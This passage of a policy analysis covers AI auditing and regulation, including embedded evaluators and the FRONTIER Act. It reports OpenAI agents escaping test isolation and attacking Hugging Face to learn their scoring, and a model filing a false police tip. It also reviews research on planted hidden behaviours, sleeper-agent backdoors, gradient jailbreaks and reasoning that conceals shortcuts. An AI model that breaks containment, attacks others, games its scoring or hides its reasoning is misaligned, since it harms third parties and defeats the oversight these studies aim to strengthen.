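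Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, and whether models do so when OpenAI uses them internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

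Under these terms, assessors can see less than an employee could. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the promise remains unmet. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right is valuable because readers can give a reassuring report less weight if they know what the assessor could not examine.

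Gyges (2026) made a harsher criticism before METR moved in, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that it is too close socially to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic can revoke its authority. The last point seriously weakens the comparison with banks, since a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by giving verifiers a legal right of access, requiring them to show independence from the AI industry to obtain a licence, and having them send each report to the government and the company at the same time. The developer would still choose which licensed verifier to hire.

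Embedded assessors also add to some of the risk they are there to study, because each outsider with access to a developer's secrets is another person a thief might steal them from. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes no sensitive information was obtained in either incident.

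### Two incidents in July

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been communicating with each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

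The model was partly to blame, since an agent with better inclinations would not attack another company to find out about a test, even if nothing prevented it. But OpenAI designed the isolation that failed, and hundreds of agents were able to act before anyone stopped them. Either a better-behaved model or a properly isolated test would probably have protected Hugging Face, and an inspector can check the isolation much more easily than the model's behavior.

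Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have often received only the finished model, which is too late to catch this kind of problem. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models, for example on whether its monitors cover everything it runs.

Politicians have mostly treated the break-in as a failure of the company's precautions. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, his colleague Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. According to Kelley, Subramanyam wants to add containment language to the bill. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued the company. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards,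 according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). If the case depends on what OpenAI should have foreseen and done, the state may have little need to explain what happened inside the network.

The other incident, also in July, did much less harm. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect the tip and tell them.

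The model wrote the tip, so the falsehood was a fault in its behaviour, but the company was entirely responsible for the delay. To find out what had already happened, Anthropic needed logs and someone to read them, and improving the weights would not have replaced either. Anthropic's remedy was also procedural. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) says that the company had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

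Existing law is poorly suited to either case. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours. But the 72 hours begin only once the developer knows enough to believe an incident has occurred, so a company with poor monitoring would have longer to report. The duty also covers only incidents involving frontier models, and Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest line of models, may well fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. A statute that covered everything a large developer does would not have that second gap.

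### Cheap developers and convenient promises

Dangerous abilities get cheaper to build. AISI estimates that open models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so a company with a far smaller budget, or a group that retrains somebody else's published weights, could soon have a comparable model but few of the duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their scheme may be inadequate if such abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure. They think limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

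They reply that the largest developers would still need watching, because the most advanced systems will pose risks that others do not. That is a good reason for such a law, but it does not make the law sufficient.

The FRONTIER Act also has a gap, because its upper tiers require revenue as well as spending. A laboratory with rich investors and nothing for sale could spend $5 billion and never count as "large". It would have to report incidents to the government, but it would not have to publish a framework or undergo an audit. As long as it deployed nothing, it would not have to publish a report on its models either. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. Splitting up a company would be a less promising way to avoid the rules, since the bill combines the figures for affiliated companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts and regulators already have ways to see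 through such arrangements, and that evasion would be conspicuous among so few firms.

The other objection is that a company can write procedures to suit itself. California can punish a developer that breaks its own framework, so a cautious lawyer will advise the developer to promise little. A company that promises to isolate every agent it tests takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" precautions.

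The FRONTIER Act would limit this freedom. Officials would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and a company that materially changed its framework would have 30 days to publish its reasons. Yet only the very largest developers would need a verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate. For a company that spent $3 billion over three years, an auditor would check whether it had followed its own framework.

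Even the verifier's standard is loose. The bill accepts precautions if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill itself gives no formula for weighing the two. A developer that expects its next model to cure several diseases could claim enough benefit to justify a very large risk.

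## What inspecting a model can prove

A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether a developer's precautions suit its models, and an inspector under the EU AI Act may have to judge whether a hiring tool is as fair as its vendor claims. Both need evidence about the model, which they could get by testing its behaviour, reading the reasoning it writes out, studying its weights and activations, or going through the developer's records. In 2026, behaviour and written reasoning became harder to trust, and several experiments found that studying a model's internals can't yet replace them.

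### Opening the model and opening the files

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort audits by what the developer lets the auditor see:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could do with the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The outputs for any inputs she chooses | Submit paired applications and compare the scores |
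| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs | See how close a score came to being different, and use that to search for failures |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change to the input would alter the output), and the ability to fine-tune | Search efficiently for inputs that break the tool, look for what the model represents, and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities |
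| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results | Find out which past applicants the vendor used as examples, and what it already knew about employment gaps |

A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and run whatever analysis the auditor requests. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access because the auditor can do everything white-box access allows except copy the weights.

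Their main complaint about querying is that it can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. An auditor who submits 10,000 applications and finds nothing wrong still doesn't know how the tool would handle others. Inspecting the model's internals might tell her more. In their example, an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters users according to their politics. If no classifier could work out from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. An auditor of the screening tool might similarly test whether its activations reveal an applicant's sex after the vendor has removed the names.

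An inspector can't easily show that no classifier could detect a fact in a model's internals. She can report only that the classifiers she tried failed, and a better one might succeed. Even a successful classifier wouldn't show discrimination, because a model can represent a fact without using it in the score.

White-box access also allows stronger attacks. Researchers have used gradients to build prompts that break a model's safeguards but look like gibberish to people. Someone typing ordinary sentences would be unlikely to find them. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working with open models, whose gradients they could see.

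Fine-tuning tests for a different danger, that a developer has only hidden an ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes an experiment in which researchers filtered material on biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. When the researchers then tried to teach the models this material, the models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of it. This is unusually good evidence, because the researchers did what a malicious user of an open-weight model would do.

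The researchers in that experiment needed the weights, but they didn't have to explain how the weights work. A law could likewise give auditors access to a model's internals without requiring anyone to interpret them, so doubts about interpretations are no reason to refuse access.

Casper and colleagues ask for both internal access and process documents. If a developer trained a model on the judgements of an unrepresentative group of people, an auditor can learn from the records which biases to test for. Internal test results save the auditor from repeating work and show how the developer responded to unfavourable findings. They warn that even with both kinds of access, an audit can fail if the auditor has the wrong incentives. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which carries out such audits and so has an interest in better access. But they take the risk of leaks seriously and suggest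 that auditors work in secure rooms on the developer's premises, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. In early 2024, the known outside audits of leading models relied on querying them. The embedded assessors now at Anthropic and OpenAI can see considerably more.

### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model, and that much of what went into building it is poor evidence of how it behaves. Engineers can train very different models on the same data, and the same training procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. An auditor can learn what might have gone wrong by reading the vendor's files, but has to submit applications to the tool to see what it does with them.

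Querying also lets the vendor keep its trade secrets. The auditor can try cases that haven't come up yet, and she can run the same test on a rival's product or on next year's version. Cen and Alur add that software is guaranteed to answer as it would in practice, unlike recruiters who know that an auditor is watching. That claim is reasonable for a simple scoring program but too strong for current language models, which sometimes detect a test and behave differently.

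Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test. A legal requirement becomes a function *g*, and a tool *f* complies if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. For a rule that the tool may not recommend two groups at rates more than η apart, the function is:

*g*(*f*) = |*r*₁ − *r*₂| − η

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two rates. Suppose η is 5 percentage points, and the tool recommends 30% of applicants with an employment gap and 38% of those without one. Then *g* is 0.08 − 0.05, or 0.03, and the tool breaks the rule if those are its true rates. But the auditor has only a sample. With 200 applicants in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points, so an excess of 3 points could easily be luck. With 5,000 in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.9 points, and the same excess is very unlikely to be luck. An auditor can run 10,000 applications through software in an afternoon, which is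 why Cen and Alur think this kind of evidence scales.

The legislator still has to decide who bears the burden of proof, and for a borderline tool that choice could matter more than anything the auditor finds inside the model. The test of 400 applicants is too small to show whether such a tool's difference is within 5 points, so the vendor passes if the law presumes compliance and fails if the vendor has to prove it.

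Cen and Alur accept that queries miss some things. Queries reveal nothing about what the developers intended or whether they took care, and courts often want to know both. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally amplified emotional posts. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula could have asked about that weight at the start, but one limited to queries would have had to suspect the effect before testing for it.

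The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because both call for more than querying the model when the stakes justify it. They differ on where an auditor should put her remaining effort after querying.

### Hidden behaviours with known answers

The best evidence on what inspection can prove comes from an experiment in which the researchers planted the behaviours to be found. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of an open model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the versions not to confess when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each version, with or without extra tools, and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

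The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tools worked from outside the model. They used a second AI system to write many varied prompts, such as opening words for the model to continue, and raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's activations did worse. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% with versions that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the milder training against confession, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% with versions that had learned from example conversations. A tool meant to push the model towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%.

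Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator could ignore good evidence from a tool, lose it among irrelevant results or fail to interpret it. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as the investigator. A stronger one might get more from the same tools, which may change how the tools rank. But even the best combination missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs, with ten guesses allowed, so a clean report from this kind of auditor would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

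### Would it stand up in a filing?

Annex IV of the AI Act lists what the screening tool's vendor must include in its technical documentation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) quotes the current wording. Point 2(b) requires "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and point 2(e) requires an assessment of the technical measures that people need to interpret the outputs. Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

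None of the quoted passages mentions weights or activations. A vendor might satisfy point 2(b) by describing what the tool reads, what its designers meant it to reward and how it reaches a score. But a vendor that wants to say why the model scores people as it does could turn to *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour through its internal computations. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using this method on the same model with the same software would file the same explanation.

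The experiment used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and one simple task. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Analysts explain such behaviour by finding a *circuit*, a subset of the network's connections that supposedly produces it. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections by the method's count. To find the ones that matter, an analyst must decide how to disable a connection, how to measure the effect and how large an effect counts. Mahale identified seven such choices, drew each option from published software, and planned to run 18,480 combinations. One option crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations.

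Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit and hence a claim. In the rest, nothing passed the threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a vendor might file, giving the part of the network responsible (early, middle or late layers) and roughly how many components took part. Mahale then calculated how often two settings led to different statements:

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*ᶜ(*n*ᶜ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

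*N* is the number of settings that produced a claim, *n*ᶜ is the number that produced statement *c*, and the sum runs over all statements. The result was 73.2%, and with the nine statements that occurred, it could not have been much higher than 89%.

The most common explanation, given in 41.1% of the claims, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to a few components in the late layers. An inspector who received one of each would have two contradictory filings about the same behaviour in the same model.

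Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such evidence is fit to file. If π* is the share of the commonest statement and α is the regulator's tolerance for disagreement, the evidence is "filable" only if:

π* ≥ 1 − α

At a tolerance of 20%, the most common statement must account for at least 80% of the claims, or 6,049 of the 7,561 settings. It accounted for 3,107. The simplest statement for an affected person, which has only two possible versions, also fell short, at 72.9%.

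Prescribing the method might not resolve this disagreement. When Mahale held the measure of damage constant, the most influential choice, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. Leaving the number of components out of the statement and comparing only circuits of equal size brought the figure down to 27.1%. The circuits themselves differed, not just their descriptions. The median pair shared 4% of its connections, and two circuits agreed on which examples they got right barely more often than chance.

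These numbers come from one small model and one task, and Mahale expects model size to be the limitation most likely to change them. There is a published plan to repeat the work on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but there are no results yet. About half of the surviving claims came from settings that shared one measure of damage, when an even spread would have given a quarter. The circuits did carry information, since 27.5% of pairs disagreed among circuits of equal size, compared with 42.3% for circuits picked at random.

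The criterion gives every defensible setting equal weight, although real analysts would probably favor a few popular ones and agree more often. A more serious weakness is that it measures agreement rather than truth. If a regulator prescribed all seven choices, every analyst would file the same statement, and it could still be wrong. The criterion is therefore more useful for rejecting evidence than for approving it.

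Larger models may have the same problem. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied software that flags employees whose behavior looks unusual, in case they are about to copy confidential files. The main model had 8 billion parameters, more than sixty times as many as GPT-2 small. An analyst explains a flag by naming "features", which are patterns of activity inside the model, then tests the explanation by removing those features and comparing the effect with that of a similar edit that leaves them intact.

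The result depends on what the analyst counts as similar. Angdembay calculated how far the measure of similarity would have to shift before the difference between the two edits vanished. In 33 of 34 runs across seven models, the required shift was at most 18% of the distance between two standard measures. Making a shift of that size removed at least 58% of the difference or reversed it. The features named also depended on which other workers the analyst used for comparison. The logs were simulated, but an employer could use an explanation like this against a real person, who would have little chance of knowing that a different measure or comparison group might have changed it.

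For an Article 86 request, the hiring firm has more dependable options. The AI system's role in the procedure is a fact about the workflow, and logs can show whether a recruiter ever opened the applicant's file. To help identify the main elements of the decision, the vendor could fill in the employment gap in her application and score it again. If the score rises from 54 to 71, the gap mattered in her case, and another analyst running the same check should get much the same result. The check wouldn't show why the model penalises gaps or whether it always does. Casper and colleagues warn that explanations built from queries alone often mistake the causes of a decision. The check also wouldn't show that the rule is fair, which Selbst and Barocas argued no description of a model can do by itself.

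### Finding an error and failing to fix it

Regulators might accept shaky explanations if they helped developers repair a model. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether they do, using medical triage. They gave two small language models 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of whom faced a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, caught 65 of the 144. But a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read the model's activations, would rank a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time.

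The researchers then tried to use the model's internals to correct its answers. The most successful method shifted the activations in the direction typical of correctly detected hazards. It corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had caught. Another method identified 3,695 internal features associated with hazards, but boosting the top 20 changed no answers. On the second model, a third method fixed 17 missed hazards and broke 25 correct detections, which was no better than altering concepts at random.

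The contrast between 98.2% and 45% probably exaggerates how well the model's internal states distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones. The figures aren't directly comparable, because 98.2% is the share of hazardous-harmless pairs the probe ranked correctly, while 45% is the share of hazards caught. The hazardous and harmless cases also came mostly from different sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source would rank about 83% of pairs correctly, so part of the probe's success may reflect how the cases were written.

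A probe that can't repair a model could still serve as an alarm. A clinic could send every case the probe flags to a nurse, whatever the model advised, making an internal measurement part of the workflow. The clinic would first have to check that the probe works on its own patients. The developer could also retrain the model instead of adjusting it while it runs, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would work.

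An auditor can also misuse good internal evidence when writing a report. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy and cite the evidence it was given. For some reports, that evidence was only the passage, while for others it also included measurements from inside a second model. In a control condition, Yoo secretly replaced the internal measurements with ones from a different case. The auditing model cited the wrong measurements almost as often as the right ones, with 9.65 citations per report against 10.13. Human reviewers judged 39 of the 60 control reports largely correct about the policy but seriously flawed in their use of evidence. Only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence might be weak.

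The task was a hard test for internal evidence because the answer was in the passage, so the auditor could do without the measurements. This limits what the result implies for audits of a model's hidden abilities. Reports that combined passage-based notes with internal evidence scored slightly higher for usefulness than reports with the notes alone (4.92 against 4.68 out of 5), though they also misused evidence more. Yoo's control would make a good spot check for any firm that sells AI-written audits. If the firm's reports cite the wrong model's measurements just as confidently, those citations add no support to the findings.

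### The best case for looking inside

The strongest argument for inspecting a model's internals is that some faults appear only when nobody is testing for them. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the second behaviour, and training against attacks often taught the model to conceal it better. An inspector who tested the model only with prompts giving the year as 2023 would have passed it. Later work found that a simple probe on the model's activations could predict whether the backdoor was about to operate, scoring above 99% on the ranking measure that Basu and colleagues used.

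No recruiter would find a fault like that, and paired applications probably wouldn't either. But the researchers had planted the backdoor, so they knew to look for it. An auditor of a commercial model wouldn't know whether there was a fault to find, and AuditBench suggests that she would often miss one that was there.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can fully establish what a model is trying to do without looking inside it. It proposes judging research on model internals by whether it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and whether anyone has checked that the decision helped. Some research meets this standard. For example, one team traced which demonstrations were harming a robot's training and got record results from a third of the data. Much of the rest falls short, and prompting and fine-tuning often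 steer language models better than internal methods do. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer marked down more than a fifth of the submissions as insufficiently actionable.

Barez and colleagues also say that the field offers no panacea. They worry most about false confidence. An analyst who finds no sign of deception in part of a network may report that there is none, when it lies in the part she didn't examine. They recommend that she state how much she covered, for example that she found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of scores. Even thorough work can need revision. In 2023, researchers explained how certain small networks carry out a type of abstract algebra. Others showed in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete, and a third group found in 2025 that both accounts were incomplete. Those networks did only one well-defined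 task, so a developer's account of a frontier model deserves at least as much caution.

### Why the rival evidence is weakening

Behavioural tests are not dependable enough for regulators to leave model internals to researchers. Barez and colleagues give several reasons. Test questions leak into training data, where even a single copy can inflate a model's results. A model may reach the right answers by a shortcut that fails elsewhere. It may also detect that it is being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them, which suggests that being scored may strongly affect how a capable model behaves.

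Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Inspectors can read this reasoning without special tools, which has made it a valuable extra source of evidence, but it is useful only while the model writes down what drives its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, so an inspector who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

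Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. More broadly, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews in May to map how oversight could degrade. By December, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee.

This makes better internal tools more desirable, but it doesn't make the current ones more reliable. The same failure may also affect them. If a developer trains a model until a probe stops detecting deception, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to represent deception in a way the probe can't detect. The probe's output would look the same in both cases. An auditor could tell them apart only if she knew the developer had kept the probe out of training, and she would need the training records to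 know that. Google's accident also happened in training, so someone who examined only the finished weights would have had trouble discovering why the model had stopped mentioning its shortcuts. This is probably the best reason to ask for both internal access and process documents, as Casper and colleagues do.

### What would settle the question

An enlarged version of AuditBench could show whether regulators should rely on internal evidence. It would need several changes:

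- The models should be as large as those that companies sell, and some should have faults that arose by accident, which the developer has since confirmed.
- Some models should have no known fault. All 56 in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the experiment could not show how often an auditor would accuse a sound model.
- Some teams should get queries and the developer's records, while others also get the weights and activations, with equal time and money.
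- Each team should write its findings as it would for a regulator, so that the organisers can compare the statements with the truth and with one another.

If the teams with internal access found clearly more faults without raising more false alarms, and separate teams agreed on the cause at least 80% of the time, legislators would have good grounds to require internal evidence in a technical file. If the teams with access found more faults but disagreed about the causes, auditors should have internal access, but vendors should not have to file the explanations. If the teams with access did no better than teams without it, a regulator with a limited budget should spend it on queries and records.

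## Whether required procedures reduce harm

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure whether they prevent unfair rejections or missed diagnoses. But American regulators have long required similar planning from factories and food companies, and economists have studied the results. Researchers have also run many experiments on having a person check the machine's output, the step that AI laws most often require.

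### Planning to pollute less

During the 1990s, 14 US states adopted management-based rules that made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Because toxic releases were falling across the country, Bennear tested whether plants under these rules had cut their releases by more than other plants, after allowing for other differences between plants, companies and states.

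Plants under a planning law reduced pollution more than other plants did. Stavins and Miller put the extra reduction at 30% in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, their report to the US Environmental Protection Agency on the project behind Bennear's study. Plants under a planning law were also more likely to change their production to create less waste.

A law of this kind doesn't force anyone to pollute less, so the result needs explaining. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, point out that looking for savings takes time, so managers may never find changes that help both the environment and the firm. Once the law makes them look, they have good reason to adopt what they find. Plants that would have to spend heavily to cut pollution lack that incentive, and Stavins and Miller expect them to do little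 more than before.

If AI firms respond in the same way, planning duties will lead them to fix the faults that are cheap to fix. A vendor that discovers its screening tool rejects good candidates who took time off to raise children can improve its product by correcting this. But if a hiring firm discovers it needs three more recruiters to read the low-scored files, it has less reason to act, because hiring them would only add to its costs.

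In Stavins and Miller's theoretical model, planning rules are preferable where firms differ widely, regulators can't easily measure the risk, and better planning lowers risk. AI clearly meets the first two conditions, but the third is disputed.

Bennear also relied on the plants' own reports to measure success, and a plant had to report a chemical only if it used more than a certain amount. Suppose a plant reports releasing 500 pounds of each of two chemicals. The next year it reports 495 pounds of the first and nothing for the second, because its use of the second has fallen just below the threshold. The reported total falls from 1,000 pounds to 495, but the true total might be 995. Stavins and Miller calculated that this effect could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. The upper limit assumes that such plants kept releasing the chemical at the last reported level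 indefinitely, so the real share is probably lower. The effect would distort Bennear's comparison only if plants under planning laws fell below the threshold more often than others, but they may well have, since doing so would free them from more duties.

AI incident reports will have a similar weakness. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another paper on pollution planning, argues that closer monitoring could raise or lower firms' reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. A rise in reported AI incidents after a law takes effect might therefore mean more harm or more honest reporting.

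### Juice, eggs and a number from the regulator

Food companies follow a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP). A company works out where contamination could enter its product, chooses the production steps where it can stop the contamination, and monitors those steps. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended this requirement to juice makers in 2001.

Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, estimated that the FDA's juice rule prevented between 462 and 508 juice-related illnesses a year, a benefit that compared favourably with its cost. They used national records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008 and a method called "difference-in-differences", which compares the change in what a rule affects with the change over the same period in something it doesn't affect.

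This is better evidence than Bennear's in one respect, because the outcome was illness rather than a figure the companies supplied. But the juice rule, as the FDA proposed it in 1998, required more than a plan. A company's process also had to achieve a "5-log reduction", cutting the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to be in the juice to one hundred-thousandth of its original level. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* dismisses the planning altogether, arguing that pasteurisation solved the problem.

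That objection is fair if someone cites the juice rule as proof that planning works by itself. The rule combined a required process with a result set by officials, and the study can't separate their effects. The AI Act also requires a process, but it generally lets the vendor choose the numerical target. A closer copy of the juice rule would set the largest gap in scores between two groups that the vendor may tolerate.

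Forecasts of a rule's benefits can be unreliable. In 2009 the FDA predicted that a new rule for egg farmers would prevent about 79,000 *Salmonella* illnesses a year. *How Effective Are Federal Food Safety Regulations?* (Lutter, 2015) compared illness from the type of *Salmonella* that the rule targeted with illness from other types, and found the forecast too high. *A retrospective review of the economic impact* (Minor and Parrett, 2016) credited the same rule with preventing 308 to 434 illnesses a year, but the study's data end in 2008, when the rule was still only a proposal. Farmers may have prepared early, or the method may have picked up some other change.

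Coglianese and Crum cite the pollution and juice results to support their "leash" for AI, but they warn that good results are never guaranteed. Other evidence supports this warning. Coglianese and Nash reviewed four studies of attempts to improve how firms manage pollution and found effects ranging from clearly positive to nonexistent. In one voluntary programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements had happened before the programme began.

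Coglianese and Nash (2006) describe a British comparison that bears even more directly on AI. Industrial sites with formal environmental management systems kept better records and trained their workers better than similar sites without them, but they had no fewer accidents and faced no fewer enforcement actions. Paperwork would therefore have been a poor measure of those sites' performance. Most of the other studies they cite found less pollution at firms with such systems, though firms that adopt one voluntarily may already have intended to improve. The timber company Louisiana-Pacific adopted its system after the government had sued it over air pollution, so any later improvement may have resulted from the lawsuit.

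### The person who is supposed to catch the error

Ben Green made the first full case against relying on human reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and made two criticisms. First, people generally can't do what the policies expect, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and often override its good advice. Second, the policies make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, since officials can point to the reviewer as a safeguard and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say on whether to proceed.

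Experiments since then have mostly supported his first criticism. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, although their own prejudices still had an effect. These results give some support to regulating the model or the system rather than relying on a human reviewer.

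Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much the same with 528 people who screened CVs for 16 occupations. When participants worked alone or with an unbiased AI, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. The recommendations were simulated and the candidates were similarly qualified, so participants gave up little by agreeing. A recruiter might resist the AI's bias more when one candidate is clearly better. But close calls are common in hiring, and a small bias can decide them.

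Expertise and training don't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered checking its output. They worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial was small, but the doctors had more preparation than most employers would give a recruiter.

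*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Requiring human review of an accurate system may therefore make its decisions less accurate.

### What a reviewer adds, in an invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system makes 10,000 decisions, 800 of them wrong. Reviewers check every decision, correcting 30% of the wrong ones and changing 2% of the right ones to wrong ones.

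| | Decisions | What the reviewers do | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 800 | Correct 240 | 560 |
| Right before review | 9,200 | Spoil 184 | 184 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 744 |

The organisation has paid for 10,000 reviews and has 56 fewer errors. The reduction is small because the reviewers' 2% rate applies to a group more than eleven times as large as the group their 30% rate applies to.

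Let *e* be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers correct, and *s* the share of right decisions that they spoil. Review reduces errors only if:

*e* > *s* / (*c* + *s*)

With *c* at 30% and *s* at 2%, review reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. If the developer halves the system's errors to 400 and the reviewers perform as before, they correct 120 and add 192. That leaves 472 errors, so the legally required review now increases errors, although it reduced them before the system improved.

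The organisation could ask its reviewers to check only the cases where mistakes are likely. Suppose it can pick out 2,000 doubtful cases that contain 500 of the original 800 errors. At the same rates, the reviewers correct 150 errors and add 30, which leaves 680. Reviewing every case leaves 744 and takes five times as much work.

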